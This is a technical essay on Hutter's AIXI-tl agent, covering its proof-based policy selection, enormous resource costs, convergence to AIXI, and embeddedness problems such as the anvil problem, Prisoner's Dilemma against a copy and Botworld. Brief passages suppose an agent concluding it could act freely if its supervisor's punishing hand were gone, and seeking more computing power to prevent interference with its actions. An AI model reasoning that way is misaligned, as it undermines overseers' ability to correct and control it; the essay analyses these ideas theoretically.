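Suppose q3 is the true environment and AIXI-tl faces the same choice in every cycle. It takes A and receives 0. Because q1 would have given a reward of 4, the policy programs drop q1 from their sums, and the highest claim for A falls to 0. In the next cycle AIXI-tl takes B and receives 10. It therefore loses only one cycle's reward, although none of its programs can simulate the true environment.

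AIXI-tl would do worse if q3 also gave a reward of 4 for A. Taking A would then yield the 4 that q1 predicts, which would refute q2, the only provable reason to take B. AIXI-tl would keep taking A and receiving 4 instead of 10. AIXI would take B from the start, because it would value A at 1.5 and B at 2.8125.

Policy programs keep their working memory between cycles, so one of them could simulate q3 a little at a time. If t is a million steps and q3 needs a billion steps for each answer, the program would have the first answer after about a thousand cycles. By then it would be about a thousand answers behind, and it would never catch up.

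A proof can establish an environment's rewards even when simulating the environment would take too long. Suppose q3 spends its billion steps on a calculation that is certain to finish, then gives reward 10 for B and 0 for A whatever the result. One can prove this reward rule from q3's code without running it. If the proof of VA(p) that uses this fact fits into l_P bits, the admitted programs include one that applies the rule instead of simulating q3. This program checks that all earlier rewards followed the rule, then outputs B with a claimed value of 0.3125 + 2.5 = 2.8125. AIXI-tl finds the proof during its setup and takes B in the first cycle.

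Hutter compares this with calculating the digits of π. There are short, slow programs for this and longer, faster ones, and a fast program can replace a slow one if the two can be proved equivalent. Short programs have the largest weights in ξ, so a proof about a short program that is too slow to run can raise a claimed value considerably.

A long enough setup could replace calculations that nobody can carry out in practice. One of Hutter's examples is a message encrypted with RSA, which anyone can read if they know the prime factors of a public number. AIXI needs very little data to learn how to decrypt it, because a short program can find the factors, but every known method takes too long for large numbers. With enough setup time, AIXI-tl could in theory find the factors once and for all, though Hutter adds that no practical amount would be enough.

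### The theorem and its costs

To compare two policy programs, Hutter calls p effectively at least as intelligent as p′ if its claimed value is at least as high in every cycle and after every history. His theorem says that AIXI-tl, with the highest claim from step 6 as its own claimed value, is effectively at least as intelligent as every policy program that

- is at most l bits long,
- takes at most t steps per cycle, and
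- has a proof of VA(p) of at most l_P bits.

The proof is short. Any program that meets these conditions passes steps 1 to 3, so AIXI-tl runs it, and step 6 picks the highest claim among the programs that AIXI-tl runs. The theorem compares claimed values and leaves open how much this implies about the rewards the agents receive.

The theorem also gives the computing resources AIXI-tl requires. The next table lists them for l = 100, t = 1,000 and l_P = 1,000, leaving out constant factors.

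| | Grows in proportion to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length of AIXI-tl's own program | log(l · t · l_P) | 27 bits plus a fixed routine |
| Setup time | l_P² · 2^(l_P) | 10³⁰⁷ steps |
| Time per cycle | 2ˡ · t | 1.3 × 10³³ steps |

AIXI-tl is a very short program because it stores only the three limits and the instructions for the nine steps, and generates everything else by enumeration. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about 40 million years for each cycle and about 3 × 10²⁸¹ years for the setup.

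The setup takes so long because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings to check, and each check takes a number of steps proportional to l_P². A proof is a list of formulas, each of which must be an axiom or follow from earlier formulas, so the checker has to search through the list once for every formula on it. We can't shorten the setup by making l_P as small as l, because the last line of the proof states VA(p) and therefore contains p. Hutter expects l_P to be much larger than l. With the numbers in the table, the total time spent on cycles would equal the setup time after about 8 × 10²⁷³ cycles.

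### Trading the factor 2ˡ for a constant

Leonid Levin had already found an algorithm with a similar factor in 1973. Levin search solves problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs all programs in parallel, gives each program of length l a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computing time, and checks every output until one is correct. If a 100-bit program can find and check a solution in t steps, Levin search takes at most 2¹⁰⁰ · t steps.

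Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaces most of this factor with a fixed cost that does not depend on the input. As *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains, a problem is well-defined in his sense if one can prove that a solution method is correct and can also prove a bound on its running time that is quick to compute. The algorithm searches through proofs instead of trying out programs. It starts with a slow program or a formal specification, which we can call p\*, and runs three processes at once:

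- Process A has 10 per cent of the computing time and goes through all proofs. When it finds a proof that some program p computes the same function as p\* and takes at most t_p(x) steps on every input x, it adds p and t_p to a list.
- Process B has another 10 per cent. It calculates the time bounds on the list for the current input and records which program has the lowest.
- Process C has the remaining 80 per cent. It runs the program with the lowest bound so far for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting again each time with whichever program is then the best. When a program finishes, C prints the result and everything stops.

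For every program p that process A can find, the total time is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p.

The factor of 5 comes from process C. Its last run may be twice as long as necessary, and all its earlier runs together take about as long as the last one, which brings the factor to 4. Dividing 4 by 0.8, C's share of the computing time, gives 5. Hutter notes that giving C a larger share can bring the factor close to 4, and the summary of his later book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives a factor of 1 + ε, where ε is a small positive number.

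Hutter's example is the multiplication of two n × n tables of numbers. The usual method takes about 2n³ steps, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes a multiple of n^2.81. Nobody knew whether a method existed that takes only d · n² log n steps for some constant d. If one exists, and it can be proved to work and to be that fast, Hutter's algorithm already multiplies large tables in about 5d · n² log n steps, even if nobody has discovered the method.

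The exponential cost is now in the constants:

d_p = 40 · 2^(ℓ(p) + ℓ(t_p)) and c_p ≈ 40 · 2^(ℓ(proof) + 1) · ℓ(proof)²,

where the formula for c_p again leaves out a constant factor. For a proof of 1,000 bits, c_p is about 9 × 10³⁰⁸ steps. If p has 100 bits, Levin search multiplies its running time by 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is enormous but still much less for any ordinary problem. Hutter's algorithm is faster only if p itself needs more than about 7 × 10²⁷⁸ steps. He acknowledges that these constants are tremendous, and calls his own result a warning about statements that ignore constants.

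The factor also returns if the time bound is hard to calculate. Running p may be the only way to find out how long it takes, and then d_p multiplies the whole running time. Hutter describes AIXI-tl as a precursor of his algorithm for this case.

Considering only programs with proofs also avoids a conflict with Manuel Blum's theorem that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and faster ones. But the formal system can't prove that the new algorithm computes the same function as p\*. As Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter, such a proof would show that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. One has to argue for the algorithm's correctness from outside the system.

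In 2003, Hutter called this algorithm "an elegant theoretical solution" to the problem of the factor 2ˡ in AIXI-tl, but gave no details. One way to apply it would be to use AIXI-tl itself as the slow program p\*. The algorithm can handle a continuing stream of inputs and outputs, and process A doesn't depend on the input, so the constant c_p would be added to the agent's running time only once. The agent would then take about five times as long as the fastest program that provably behaves exactly like AIXI-tl. If such a program needed only 1,000 · t steps per cycle, the agent would need about 5,000 · t. The theorem doesn't show that any program is that fast, though, and if every equivalent program takes about 2ˡ · t steps, the factor remains.

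### AIXI-tl in the 2024 textbook

The online summary of *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) describes the textbook as both a prequel and a sequel to Hutter's earlier book. The summary emphasises practical approximations of AIXI and doesn't mention a new version of AIXI-tl. The announcement *New intro textbook on AIXI* lists a chapter on computational aspects, but its author expected the book to compile existing research and doubted it would contain new results.

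The adapted first chapter in Catt's thesis describes AIXI-tl in two sentences, as an approximation that runs in time O(t), uses space O(l) and converges to AIXI as both limits grow. It doesn't mention proofs or claimed values, so it gives no reason to think the construction has changed. These bounds fit a single policy program better than the whole agent. The 2003 algorithm keeps the working memory of every admitted program from one cycle to the next, which can take far more space than l. Its time per cycle is O(t) only if l is fixed, so that the factor 2ˡ counts as a constant.

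## What the AIXI-tl theorem does and does not guarantee

In the abstract of his 2003 paper, Hutter calls AIXI-tl "effectively more intelligent" than any other agent with the same limits on time and length. Later he drops "effectively" and writes that AIXI-tl can do every job as well as the best such agent, apart from the extra computing time. His theorem supports only the first statement, because "effectively" refers to claimed values, not to the rewards the agents would collect.

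### Claimed values and rewards

Hutter also ranks agents by their true expected reward under ξ, and suggests that the ranking by claims approximates this one. A valid claim of 0.6 does mean a true value of at least 0.6. But a program that performs very well and claims 0 ranks below one that performs badly and has a provable claim of 0.01. The ranking by claims also leaves many pairs of programs unordered, because each claims more than the other after some histories.

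Even a high and valid claim is weak evidence of how much reward AIXI-tl will receive. The claim assumes that the program stays in control up to the horizon, but AIXI-tl chooses a program again in every cycle. The following example is not Hutter's. Suppose the agent lives for two cycles and only one environment program matters. The rewards below already include that program's weight. In cycle 1, action W gives a reward of 0.5 but leads to no reward in cycle 2, while action X gives no immediate reward. If the agent chose X, then in cycle 2 action Y gives 0.6 and action Z gives 0.2.

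| Program | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2, after X | Total if it acted alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | X, claims 0.6 | Y, claims 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Q | X, claims 0.2 | Z, claims 0.2 | 0.2 |
| R | W, claims 0.5 | Z, claims 0 | 0.5 |
| AIXI-tl | follows P: X | follows Q: Z | 0.2 |

All these claims are valid. In cycle 1, P computes that X followed by Y is worth 0.6. In cycle 2 it still recommends Y, but because it did not store its earlier results, it can justify a claim of only 0.1 in the time available. Q's claim of 0.2 is now the highest, so AIXI-tl follows Q and ends with 0.2, although R would have collected 0.5 under the same limits. The theorem still holds, because AIXI-tl followed the highest valid claim in each cycle. P's claim fell only because it lacked computing time, and no percept gave evidence against it.

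Suppose we add a program S that makes the same plan as P but stores its results, so that it can claim 0.6 in both cycles. If S fits within the limits, AIXI-tl takes Y and receives 0.6. But one consistent program is not enough in general. R's claims are consistent, and P displaced it anyway. Every program that might win a vote would have to satisfy a condition like this one:

claim now ≤ expected reward in this cycle + expected claim in the next cycle,

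assuming that the program follows its own advice. P violates the condition, because 0.6 is more than 0 + 0.1. If all admitted programs satisfy it and the agent's lifetime is fixed, AIXI-tl's own expected reward is at least as high as the highest claim. The reason is that the winner's next claim cannot exceed the highest claim in the next cycle, so

highest claim now ≤ expected reward in this cycle + expected highest claim in the next cycle.

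Applying this to each later cycle in turn leaves only rewards on the right-hand side.

Hutter's algorithm does not require this condition, but it could search for proofs of the condition instead of VA(p), since the same argument shows that the condition implies VA(p). A program that simulates environment programs can meet the condition by keeping its plan and its simulations from one cycle to the next. The proof would also have to cover the program's running time, because AIXI-tl replaces a claim with 0 whenever a program exceeds t steps. The repaired theorem would still be about expected reward under ξ, which can be far from the reward in the true environment if the prior is bad.

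### Hutter's own list of limits

The most important of the limits Hutter names is that AIXI-tl is superior only to programs that justify their actions with high claims. A program might find good actions quickly but need an unreasonably long time to show that they are good. Hutter doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, a program can construct good actions without anything resembling a justification. But he concedes that it may be impossible to turn this justification into a lower bound on V(p) in a reasonable time.

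The deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learned to play Atari games from screen pixels, illustrates the difficulty. Leike reports that it reached 75 per cent of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 games, and that no convergence guarantee was known in 2016 for learning values with nonlinear approximations such as neural networks. DQN estimates the future reward of each action, so its output has the form that AIXI-tl expects, but nothing prevents the estimates from being too high. A program that took DQN's actions and always claimed a value of 0 would be a valid approximation, but it would lose to any program that could prove a value of 0.001.

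Some valid programs have no validity proof short enough to fit in l_P bits. Raising l_P by ten bits would admit a few more of them but make the setup take about a thousand times as long. Other valid programs have no proof at all. One example is a program that spends all its cycles searching for proofs of lower bounds on its own value, in the same formal system as AIXI-tl's setup, and claims the best bound it has found. A proof in that system that the program is valid would show that the system never proves an absurdly high value and is therefore consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The same limit applies to Hutter's algorithm for well-defined problems. Hutter's remark that VA(p) is easy to prove for programs that check their own claims therefore holds only if they check them by simulation or with proofs in a weaker system.

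A program must also be able to continue what another program has started. Hutter's example is chess, where it is usually very hard to take over another player's game. Suppose one program opens with a gambit, giving up a pawn for an attack that only it knows how to conduct. A program that plays better overall may then be unable to claim a high value in that position, so it can take over only when the next game begins. Hutter expects little trouble in environments that consist of independent episodes. In an environment that never resets, a program that would have done best from the first cycle may never have a good opportunity to take over.

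Finally, the setup takes so long that Hutter considers the time bound per cycle to be of limited practical significance. He mentions genetic algorithms and advanced theorem provers as cleverer ways to search for programs and proofs. But he admits that this seems to have "transferred the AI problem just to a different level", since finding good programs and proving things about them is itself a task for an intelligent system.

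### Evidence without a shared posterior

AIXI-tl has no shared posterior over environment programs. Each policy program receives the history and determines which environment programs to simulate and how to use the results. A percept can change AIXI-tl's action only by changing some policy program's claimed value or recommended action. Even if environment program q3 has predicted every percept correctly for a thousand cycles, its record doesn't affect AIXI-tl's action unless some admitted policy program can simulate q3 or use a proof about it.

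AIXI-tl also fails to combine evidence from different programs. Suppose four environment programs agree with the history, and each takes more than half of the t steps to simulate, so no policy program can run two of them. One contributes 0.5 to the value of action A, and the other three each contribute 0.2 to the value of action B.

| | Value or claim for A | Value or claim for B | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
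| AIXI | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
| Bounded mixture that includes all four | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
| AIXI-tl | 0.5 | 0.2 | A |

The bounded mixture runs each environment program for up to t steps and adds up the results. AIXI-tl gives each policy program t steps and uses only the highest claim, so it doesn't add together three separate reasons for B. A policy program would overcome this if it could prove something about all three environments without running them, or if it had simulated them over several earlier cycles.

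Experiments are harder still. In the earlier example, the agent has two cycles left and two possible environment programs, A and B. L yields a reward of 0.4 under both, but R yields a reward only under B, so AIXI starts with R to find out which program is true. Whether AIXI-tl does the same depends on how much its policy programs can simulate.

| What the policy programs can simulate | Highest claim starting with L | Highest claim starting with R | First action |
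|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.20 | 0.10 | L |
| A for both cycles, B for one | 0.25 | 0.225 | L |
| A and B for both cycles | 0.30 | 0.35 | R |

In the middle row, some policy program can calculate that B gives a reward of 1 for R, but it still cannot justify the test, because the benefit of testing comes from the second reward. To test a hypothesis on purpose, AIXI-tl needs a policy program that contains the experiment and a response to each possible result, and that can prove a high enough value for the whole plan. After the result arrives, some program must again be able to claim a high value. Otherwise the agent may perform the test and ignore what it learned, just as it dropped P's plan after one cycle.

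AIXI-tl can also find useful evidence by accident, as it did when it tried action A, received 0 and then turned to B. But it has no reason to explore an action merely because it knows little about it, since everything its programs cannot simulate or prove counts as zero reward. Wyeth and Hutter examine a similar pessimism towards environment programs that stop giving output, and say that treating the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. AIXI-tl's pessimism is useful because it makes lower bounds provable, but it also applies to environment programs that are merely slow.

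Upper bounds like those Katayama's agent calculates would help AIXI-tl recognise when an untested hypothesis might matter. But AIXI-tl cannot in general obtain them, because the total weight of the programs that will eventually answer is uncomputable.

A teacher could supply some of the missing reasoning by putting a proof about a slow environment program in an observation. Suppose the proof is written in a weaker formal system than the one AIXI-tl uses in its setup. A short policy program can then check the proof and claim the value it establishes. Checking a proof takes far less time than finding one, so the observation can let AIXI-tl use a hypothesis that none of its programs could have analysed unaided.

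### Few observations, many steps

Hutter's RSA example separates the amount of data a task requires from the amount of computation. Suppose the public number n, the product of two secret primes, is 33. Encrypting the message 4 means cubing it, which gives 64, and keeping the remainder after division by 33, which is 31. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out that raising 31 to the seventh power and again keeping the remainder recovers the message, 4.

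The same method works when n has 2,048 bits and each prime has about 1,024. A program that factors n and then decrypts the message has the same length for every n, because it reads n from its input. If the program is 1,000 bits long, a Solomonoff learner that sees each public key and coded message makes at most 1,000 mistakes in predicting the bits of the original messages. But trying all possible factors of a 2,048-bit number takes up to about 10³⁰⁸ divisions, and although faster methods exist, no known one is fast enough in practice. More messages do not reduce this work, since n already determines its factors. A fast learner also cannot predict the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, because it can have enough data but too little time to compute the answer.

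What AIXI-tl can do depends on its time limit t and its program length limit l. Suppose t is long enough to decrypt a message when the primes are known, but far too short for factoring. If l is 1,500, the policy programs include one for every possible 1,024-bit prime, with that prime written into its code. In each cycle, the program with the right prime can confirm with one division that its prime divides the modulus n, decrypt the message and justify a high claim for its answer. AIXI-tl can therefore decrypt messages even if the key changes every time, but only because running all 2¹⁵⁰⁰ programs amounts to trying every factor. If l is 500, the policy programs are too short to contain an arbitrary 1,024-bit prime.

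If n never changes, the long setup that Hutter mentions could find the factors instead. In both cases, AIXI-tl decrypts the messages using computation that falls outside its limits t and l. Comparing it with "agents limited to t steps" can therefore mislead, because AIXI-tl takes vastly more than t steps to read messages that a program with t steps and no stored prime cannot read.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

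Hutter compares AIXI-tl with a person who considers several possible reactions, estimates the consequences of each and chooses the best. He thinks the demand for rigorous proof makes AIXI-tl inferior to human thinking only in computing time, not in the quality of its output. But when the limits are fixed, the demand also affects quality, because AIXI-tl has to disregard good estimates that it cannot prove, while people often act on such estimates.

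One alternative is to give unproved mathematical statements a probability. Before anyone has calculated the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π, for example, it seems reasonable to give "this digit is 7" a probability of about 0.1. *Logical Induction* (2016) proposes a criterion for assigning such probabilities and describes a computable algorithm that satisfies it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the criterion using a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and its price is the reasoner's current probability for the statement. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no polynomial-time trading strategy that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

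Suppose a computer can quickly generate an endless series of true statements that take a long time to prove. If the reasoner always priced the newest statement at 60 cents, a trader could buy a hundred shares for 60 dollars and wait. Once the statements had all been proved, the shares would pay 100 dollars, and the trader could buy another hundred. It would never risk more than its first 60 dollars, and its profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore raise its prices for new statements in the series towards one dollar, even if each proof arrives long after the price has been set. Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as logical inductors outpacing the process that proves theorems for them.

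For AIXI-tl, each statement could be that a given program's claim is valid in a given cycle. The agent could then follow a program whose claims are very probably valid, without waiting for a proof. DQN might pass this test. But this approach has several problems.

The logical induction criterion sets no deadline for accurate prices. A logical inductor can misprice the first billion statements in a series and still satisfy the criterion, as long as traders cannot profit forever. The criterion limits the traders' computing time but does not require the reasoner to set its prices within t steps. An agent that must act in every cycle needs some bound on its errors by that cycle.

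The market may also fail to correct exaggerated claims. If p's true value is above 0.6, simulating enough environment programs will eventually prove it, but if the value is below 0.6, there may never be a proof, because the simulation can always continue and we cannot in general rule out further reward. A trader who correctly bets against the claim that the value is above 0.6 may therefore never be paid, and the claim's price need not fall to zero.

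Choosing the highest of many estimates makes errors worse. With l = 100 there are about 10³⁰ policy programs. Even if only one in 10²⁰ had a credible but greatly exaggerated value estimate, there would be ten billion such programs, and choosing the highest estimate would tend to select one of them. Hutter's requirement of proof removes this danger, as long as the formal system proves no false statements.

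An agent that uses logical induction can also keep a false belief about an action it never takes. A bet on what would happen if the agent took action B can be settled by observation only if the agent takes B. Otherwise, traders may have no way to profit from a wrong price, so the false belief can persist, as it can in AIXI with an unfortunate prior. Logical induction could still be one component of a better agent, since it uses reasoning that falls short of proof, but its criterion does not specify how to explore or choose among actions.

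### Does AIXI-tl converge to AIXI?

In 2003, Hutter expected the behaviour of AIXI-tl to converge to that of AIXI "in some sense" as t, l and l_P grow, but he gave no proof. In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter wrote that one can show convergence when the value function is lower semicomputable, citing a theorem in the 2024 textbook by Hutter and colleagues. They added that the result depends on the strength of the proof system.

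If the agent has a fixed finite lifetime and no reward is negative, a simple argument already gives convergence of expected reward:

1. As Hutter showed, programs that approximate the optimal value V\* from below can make claims arbitrarily close to it. With large enough limits, AIXI-tl therefore admits one that claims more than V\* − ε after any given history, for any ε > 0.
2. No valid claim exceeds V\*. The program that wins the vote therefore recommends an action whose best continuation is worth at least V\* − ε.
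3. Taking this action loses at most ε. A finite lifetime allows only finitely many histories, so the total loss over the lifetime tends to zero as ε does.

This argument also shows that the gap between claims and rewards closes as the limits grow. In the example with X and Y, once the limits are large enough, some program can justify a claim of nearly 0.6 in cycle 2, so AIXI-tl no longer switches to Z. AIXI-tl can often find the best action without accurate estimates. In the earlier choice between A and B, whose true values were 0.5 and 2.8125, it takes B as soon as some program can claim more than 0.5 for B, because no valid claim for A can exceed 0.5. If two actions are exactly tied, its choice may keep changing as the limits grow, but this does not reduce its reward.

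The guarantee depends on the proof system, which must be strong enough to prove that the approximating programs are valid and must prove no false statements. If it proved VA(p) for a program that always outputs a value estimate of 10¹⁰⁰, no increase in t, l or l_P would stop that program from being selected.

The argument also needs a value function that a computer can approach from below, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that negative rewards can prevent this. Katayama considers the restriction to non-negative rewards easy to remove. One could add a constant to every reward, but this can change which action is best. Suppose one action brings a reward of −1 in each of ten cycles, while another ends the interaction at once with no reward. Ending it is better, with a total of 0 rather than −10, but adding 2 to every reward makes continuing better, with a total of 10 rather than 0.

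Convergence gives no usable estimate of how large the limits must be. Hutter notes that the approximation is not uniform over cycles, so limits large enough for the first thousand cycles may be too small for later ones. For some universal machines, no program can calculate sufficient limits from the agent's lifetime and the permitted loss. If one could, running AIXI-tl with those limits would compute a near-optimal version of AIXI, and Leike and Hutter showed that this is impossible for those machines.

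An AIXI-tl that converges to AIXI also acquires AIXI's faults. With the dogmatic prior, once the limits are large enough, some policy program can prove a higher value for obeying the prescribed policy than any program can prove for deviating from it, so AIXI-tl obeys, as AIXI does. With smaller limits, its programs may be unable to simulate the environment that the prior favors, and the agent might press the other button and discover that it gives reward.

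## Environments that contain the agent or its equals

The convergence results for AIXI assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. This assumption fails if the environment contains another AIXI, because AIXI's hypotheses are environments that a program can at least approximate from below. A program that reproduced the other agent's action after every history would compute AIXI, which no program can do. The same problem arises if the environment contains the machine that AIXI runs on.

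AIXI may still predict such an environment well. If two AIXIs play a game and both make the same move every time, a very short program predicts each of them perfectly. But no theorem guarantees their behaviour will stay this simple, and each agent is in the position of a learner whose hypotheses are all false.

AIXI-tl is computable and has a short program, so an environment that contains a copy of it has positive weight in the universal mixture ξ. But AIXI-tl's policy programs run for too little time to simulate the copy within a cycle. With l = 100 and t = 1,000, AIXI-tl takes about 1.3 × 10³³ steps per cycle, while each policy program is allowed only 1,000. A policy program that spread the simulation over many cycles would need 1.3 × 10³⁰ of them to compute one action, even if it could skip the copy's setup.

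Rob Bensinger's essay *The Problem with AIXI* argues instead that AIXI-tl cannot form hypotheses about agents like itself because they are too large. That describes the bounded-mixture agent better than Hutter's construction, where the hypothesis exists but no policy program has enough compute to simulate it. A policy program could still use a fact about the copy if the setup had found a short enough proof of it.

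### A Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed on a mailing list that he had a task that people could solve easily and AIXI-tl could not, with success measured only by reward. One participant guessed that it would involve mathematical statements that are true but unprovable. Yudkowsky said no, because AIXI-tl would learn from its rewards whatever rule the examiner used to mark the answers. His task was a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. With typical payoffs, the agent's rewards are:

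| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Whatever the copy does, the agent gets more by defecting. But two identical agents in identical situations will choose alike, so they will get either 3 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting. Yudkowsky argued that an agent should evaluate an action as if every sufficiently similar decision process, including its copy's, would also choose it. People can reason this way, but he thought that AIXI-tl could not.

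He was right that simulating the copy would not lead AIXI-tl to cooperate. An environment program that contains the copy computes the copy's move from the history and uses the agent's current action only to work out the rewards. Defecting therefore earns 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. More computing time would not help, because AIXI's formula treats the agent's action as an input from outside and holds everything else fixed.

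However, the universal mixture also contains a much simpler program in which the other player does whatever the agent does. This program is allowed because an environment program may read the agent's action before it outputs the percept. It is false as a description of how the copy works, but no game between two deterministic copies will refute it as long as both receive the same percepts.

Suppose both agents have defected so far. Each gives a weight of 0.8 to "the other player always defects" and 0.2 to "the other player does whatever I do". Cooperating once would show which hypothesis is right.

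| Cycles left | Expected reward for always defecting | Expected reward for cooperating once, then choosing the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 13.2 |

With three cycles left, the agent and its copy both cooperate, which refutes the hypothesis "always defects". Defection may still be the better choice under other hypotheses, such as "the other player will cooperate from now on, whatever I do". But if the agent defects for that reason, its copy defects too, which refutes that hypothesis as well. Both programs in this example are very fast, so AIXI-tl's policy programs can simulate them and prove the values. Whether two copies of AIXI-tl cooperate in a repeated game therefore depends on the prior and the horizon, and Yudkowsky's argument does not show that they must fail.

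His argument is stronger for a single game, where the agents have no record of matching moves. A person who knows that the other player is a copy of them can infer that it will make the same choice, but AIXI-tl would first need experience of similar machines behaving alike.

One objection on the mailing list was that game theorists do not generally accept this kind of reasoning, which Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. In standard game theory, defecting is the rational choice even against a copy, so AIXI-tl would not be making a mistake. Another possible reply is that people learn to predict each other from behaviour, without simulating one another neuron by neuron. This answers the complaint that AIXI-tl cannot contain a full model of its copy, but it does not settle how an agent should choose when its choice is evidence about someone else's.

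### The anvil problem

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him. A real agent, however, runs on a physical computer that its environment can damage. Critics have suggested that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen, which is known as the anvil problem.

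AIXI chooses each action on the assumption that it will choose every later action by the same calculation. It has no hypothesis in which this assumption is false, because its hypotheses only specify which percepts follow which actions. But a hypothesis can still predict the practical effects of damage to AIXI. For example, an environment program could ignore all actions after an anvil falls on AIXI's hardware and give a reward of 0 forever. AIXI would avoid the anvil if it gave this program enough weight, even though the program doesn't represent AIXI's reasoning.

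The weight it needs depends on what else AIXI believes. Consider again an agent that safely receives a reward of 0.5 per cycle, discounts by γ = 0.99, and thinks an experiment might bring a reward of 1 per cycle forever. If failure would lose the agent only one cycle's reward, a chance of success of about 1 per cent is enough to justify the experiment. If the experiment is to drop the anvil, and failure would end all further reward, the chance must exceed 50 per cent.

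Engineers could try to teach AIXI to be careful by punishing it as it approaches dangerous things. Solomonoff's method generalises well, so after eight dangerous objects AIXI should recognise a ninth. Bensinger's essay raises two problems with this approach. Small punishments near a cliff do not rule out a large reward at the bottom. AIXI may also notice that the punishments come from a supervisor's hand pressing a button, and conclude that it could approach the cliff safely if the hand were gone.

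Another proposal is to attach a scanner to AIXI-tl's transistors, so that its percepts include its own internal states. It could then learn in detail how its hardware behaves. Bensinger replies that AIXI-tl could predict the scanner's readings without expecting damage to corrupt its memory or choices. This is true of the formula, but an agent that correctly predicted all the consequences of damage might behave sensibly without that belief.

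### Hutter's reply

According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. People long believed that their minds were separate from their bodies, and this mostly caused them no trouble. A commenter on Bensinger's essay who had also discussed the problem with Hutter describes Hutter's view that AIXI would see its own actions through its camera, as a person sees her hand holding a pen, and would build a model of its hardware from these observations.

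The analogy has a weakness, because people also feel pain. People who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly, even though they know they have bodies. An engineer could give AIXI a pain signal by lowering its reward whenever something threatens the machine it runs on, and AIXI could learn to avoid the signal without knowing what it meant.

Wyeth and Hutter eventually found that they had been assuming different definitions of how AIXI behaves after someone interferes with its actions. Suppose engineers stimulate AIXI's computer with an electrode. AIXI computes the action L, but the electrode changes it to R, and the robot's arm moves right.

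| Version of AIXI | Action it uses as its past choice | What the camera shows | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the recorded action | R | Arm moves right | R moves the arm right |
| Recalculates its past choice | L | Arm moves right | With the electrode on, the arm may not follow its choice |

The version that uses the recorded action does not treat a past action it would not have chosen as evidence about how the environment works. The other version ignores the record and works out from its percepts what it would have chosen, so it can detect interference with its actions. Wyeth proved that if a computable process corrupts this second version's actions, it receives the same expected reward as an ordinary AIXI in an environment that includes the corruption. After some harmless experiments with electrodes, it should therefore infer that an anvil would interfere with its actions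 permanently.

This argument assumes that the agent recalculates its past choices exactly. A real approximation improves with more computing time, so recalculating an old choice may give a different result even though nobody interfered. Wyeth suggests that the agent might then regard its earlier mistakes as corruption and seek more computing power to prevent new ones, but he has not proved this.

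Studying its own computer could also mislead an agent in the opposite direction. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, Paul Christiano argues that a physical approximation of AIXI is likely to doubt that its decisions affect anything. A model of physics that includes the agent's computer can predict the movements of the robot the agent controls without taking the agent's actions as input. Under that hypothesis every action has the same value, so the hypothesis doesn't help the agent choose. The choice then depends on the remaining hypotheses, however strange, and the agent may behave erratically.

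Wyeth replies that the physical model has to predict what the computer will do, which is difficult, while the agent knows its own choice for certain. If the physical model gives each movement a probability of 0.99 and the model "the arm does what I choose" gives it 1, a thousand movements reduce the physical model's relative weight by a factor of about 23,000. This reply works for exact AIXI, whose choices no program can fully reproduce. It is weaker for a computable approximation, because a program that simulated the approximation exactly would lose no weight.

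### Binding oneself in Botworld

Botworld is a toy universe in which robots move about a grid, and their processors and memories are part of the world. *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, by Nate Soares, uses it to describe a robot that runs AIXI-tl and needs another robot's help. The other robot will help only if AIXI-tl first commits by changing its own program. AIXI-tl cannot alter its source code in this setup, so it never gets the help. In a second example, one agent could exploit its partner only by doing a large amount of computation, and the partner can measure the waste heat that computers give off. A cautious partner can therefore refuse to cooperate with an agent that computes as much as AIXI-tl does.

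One objection is that the failure in the first example comes from the robot's wiring. AIXI-tl outputs symbols, which the robot turns into movements. If one of these movements rewrote the robot's memory, AIXI-tl could make the commitment. It could even represent the result as an environment that ignores its later actions and makes the robot behave in a fixed way. Any agent, however intelligent, would fail if its body could not make the necessary movement.

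Soares and one of his critics agreed on much of this. The critic objected only to the claim that Solomonoff's updating rule could never learn such facts, and Soares answered that he had not claimed this. Soares concluded that AIXI does not capture everything he wants from a model of intelligence, and that building advanced AI takes more than finding better approximations of AIXI. The waste-heat example supports this better than the commitment example does. AIXI's formula does not include the physical effects of its own calculation, although the environment could respond to them and AIXI could learn to predict those responses from its percepts.

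### Death as missing probability

In 2016 Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter proposed interpreting the universal mixture's missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Death is then a state with a reward of 0 that the agent can never leave. The agent tries to survive if all other rewards are positive and prefers to die if they are all negative, so adding a constant to every reward can reverse this preference.

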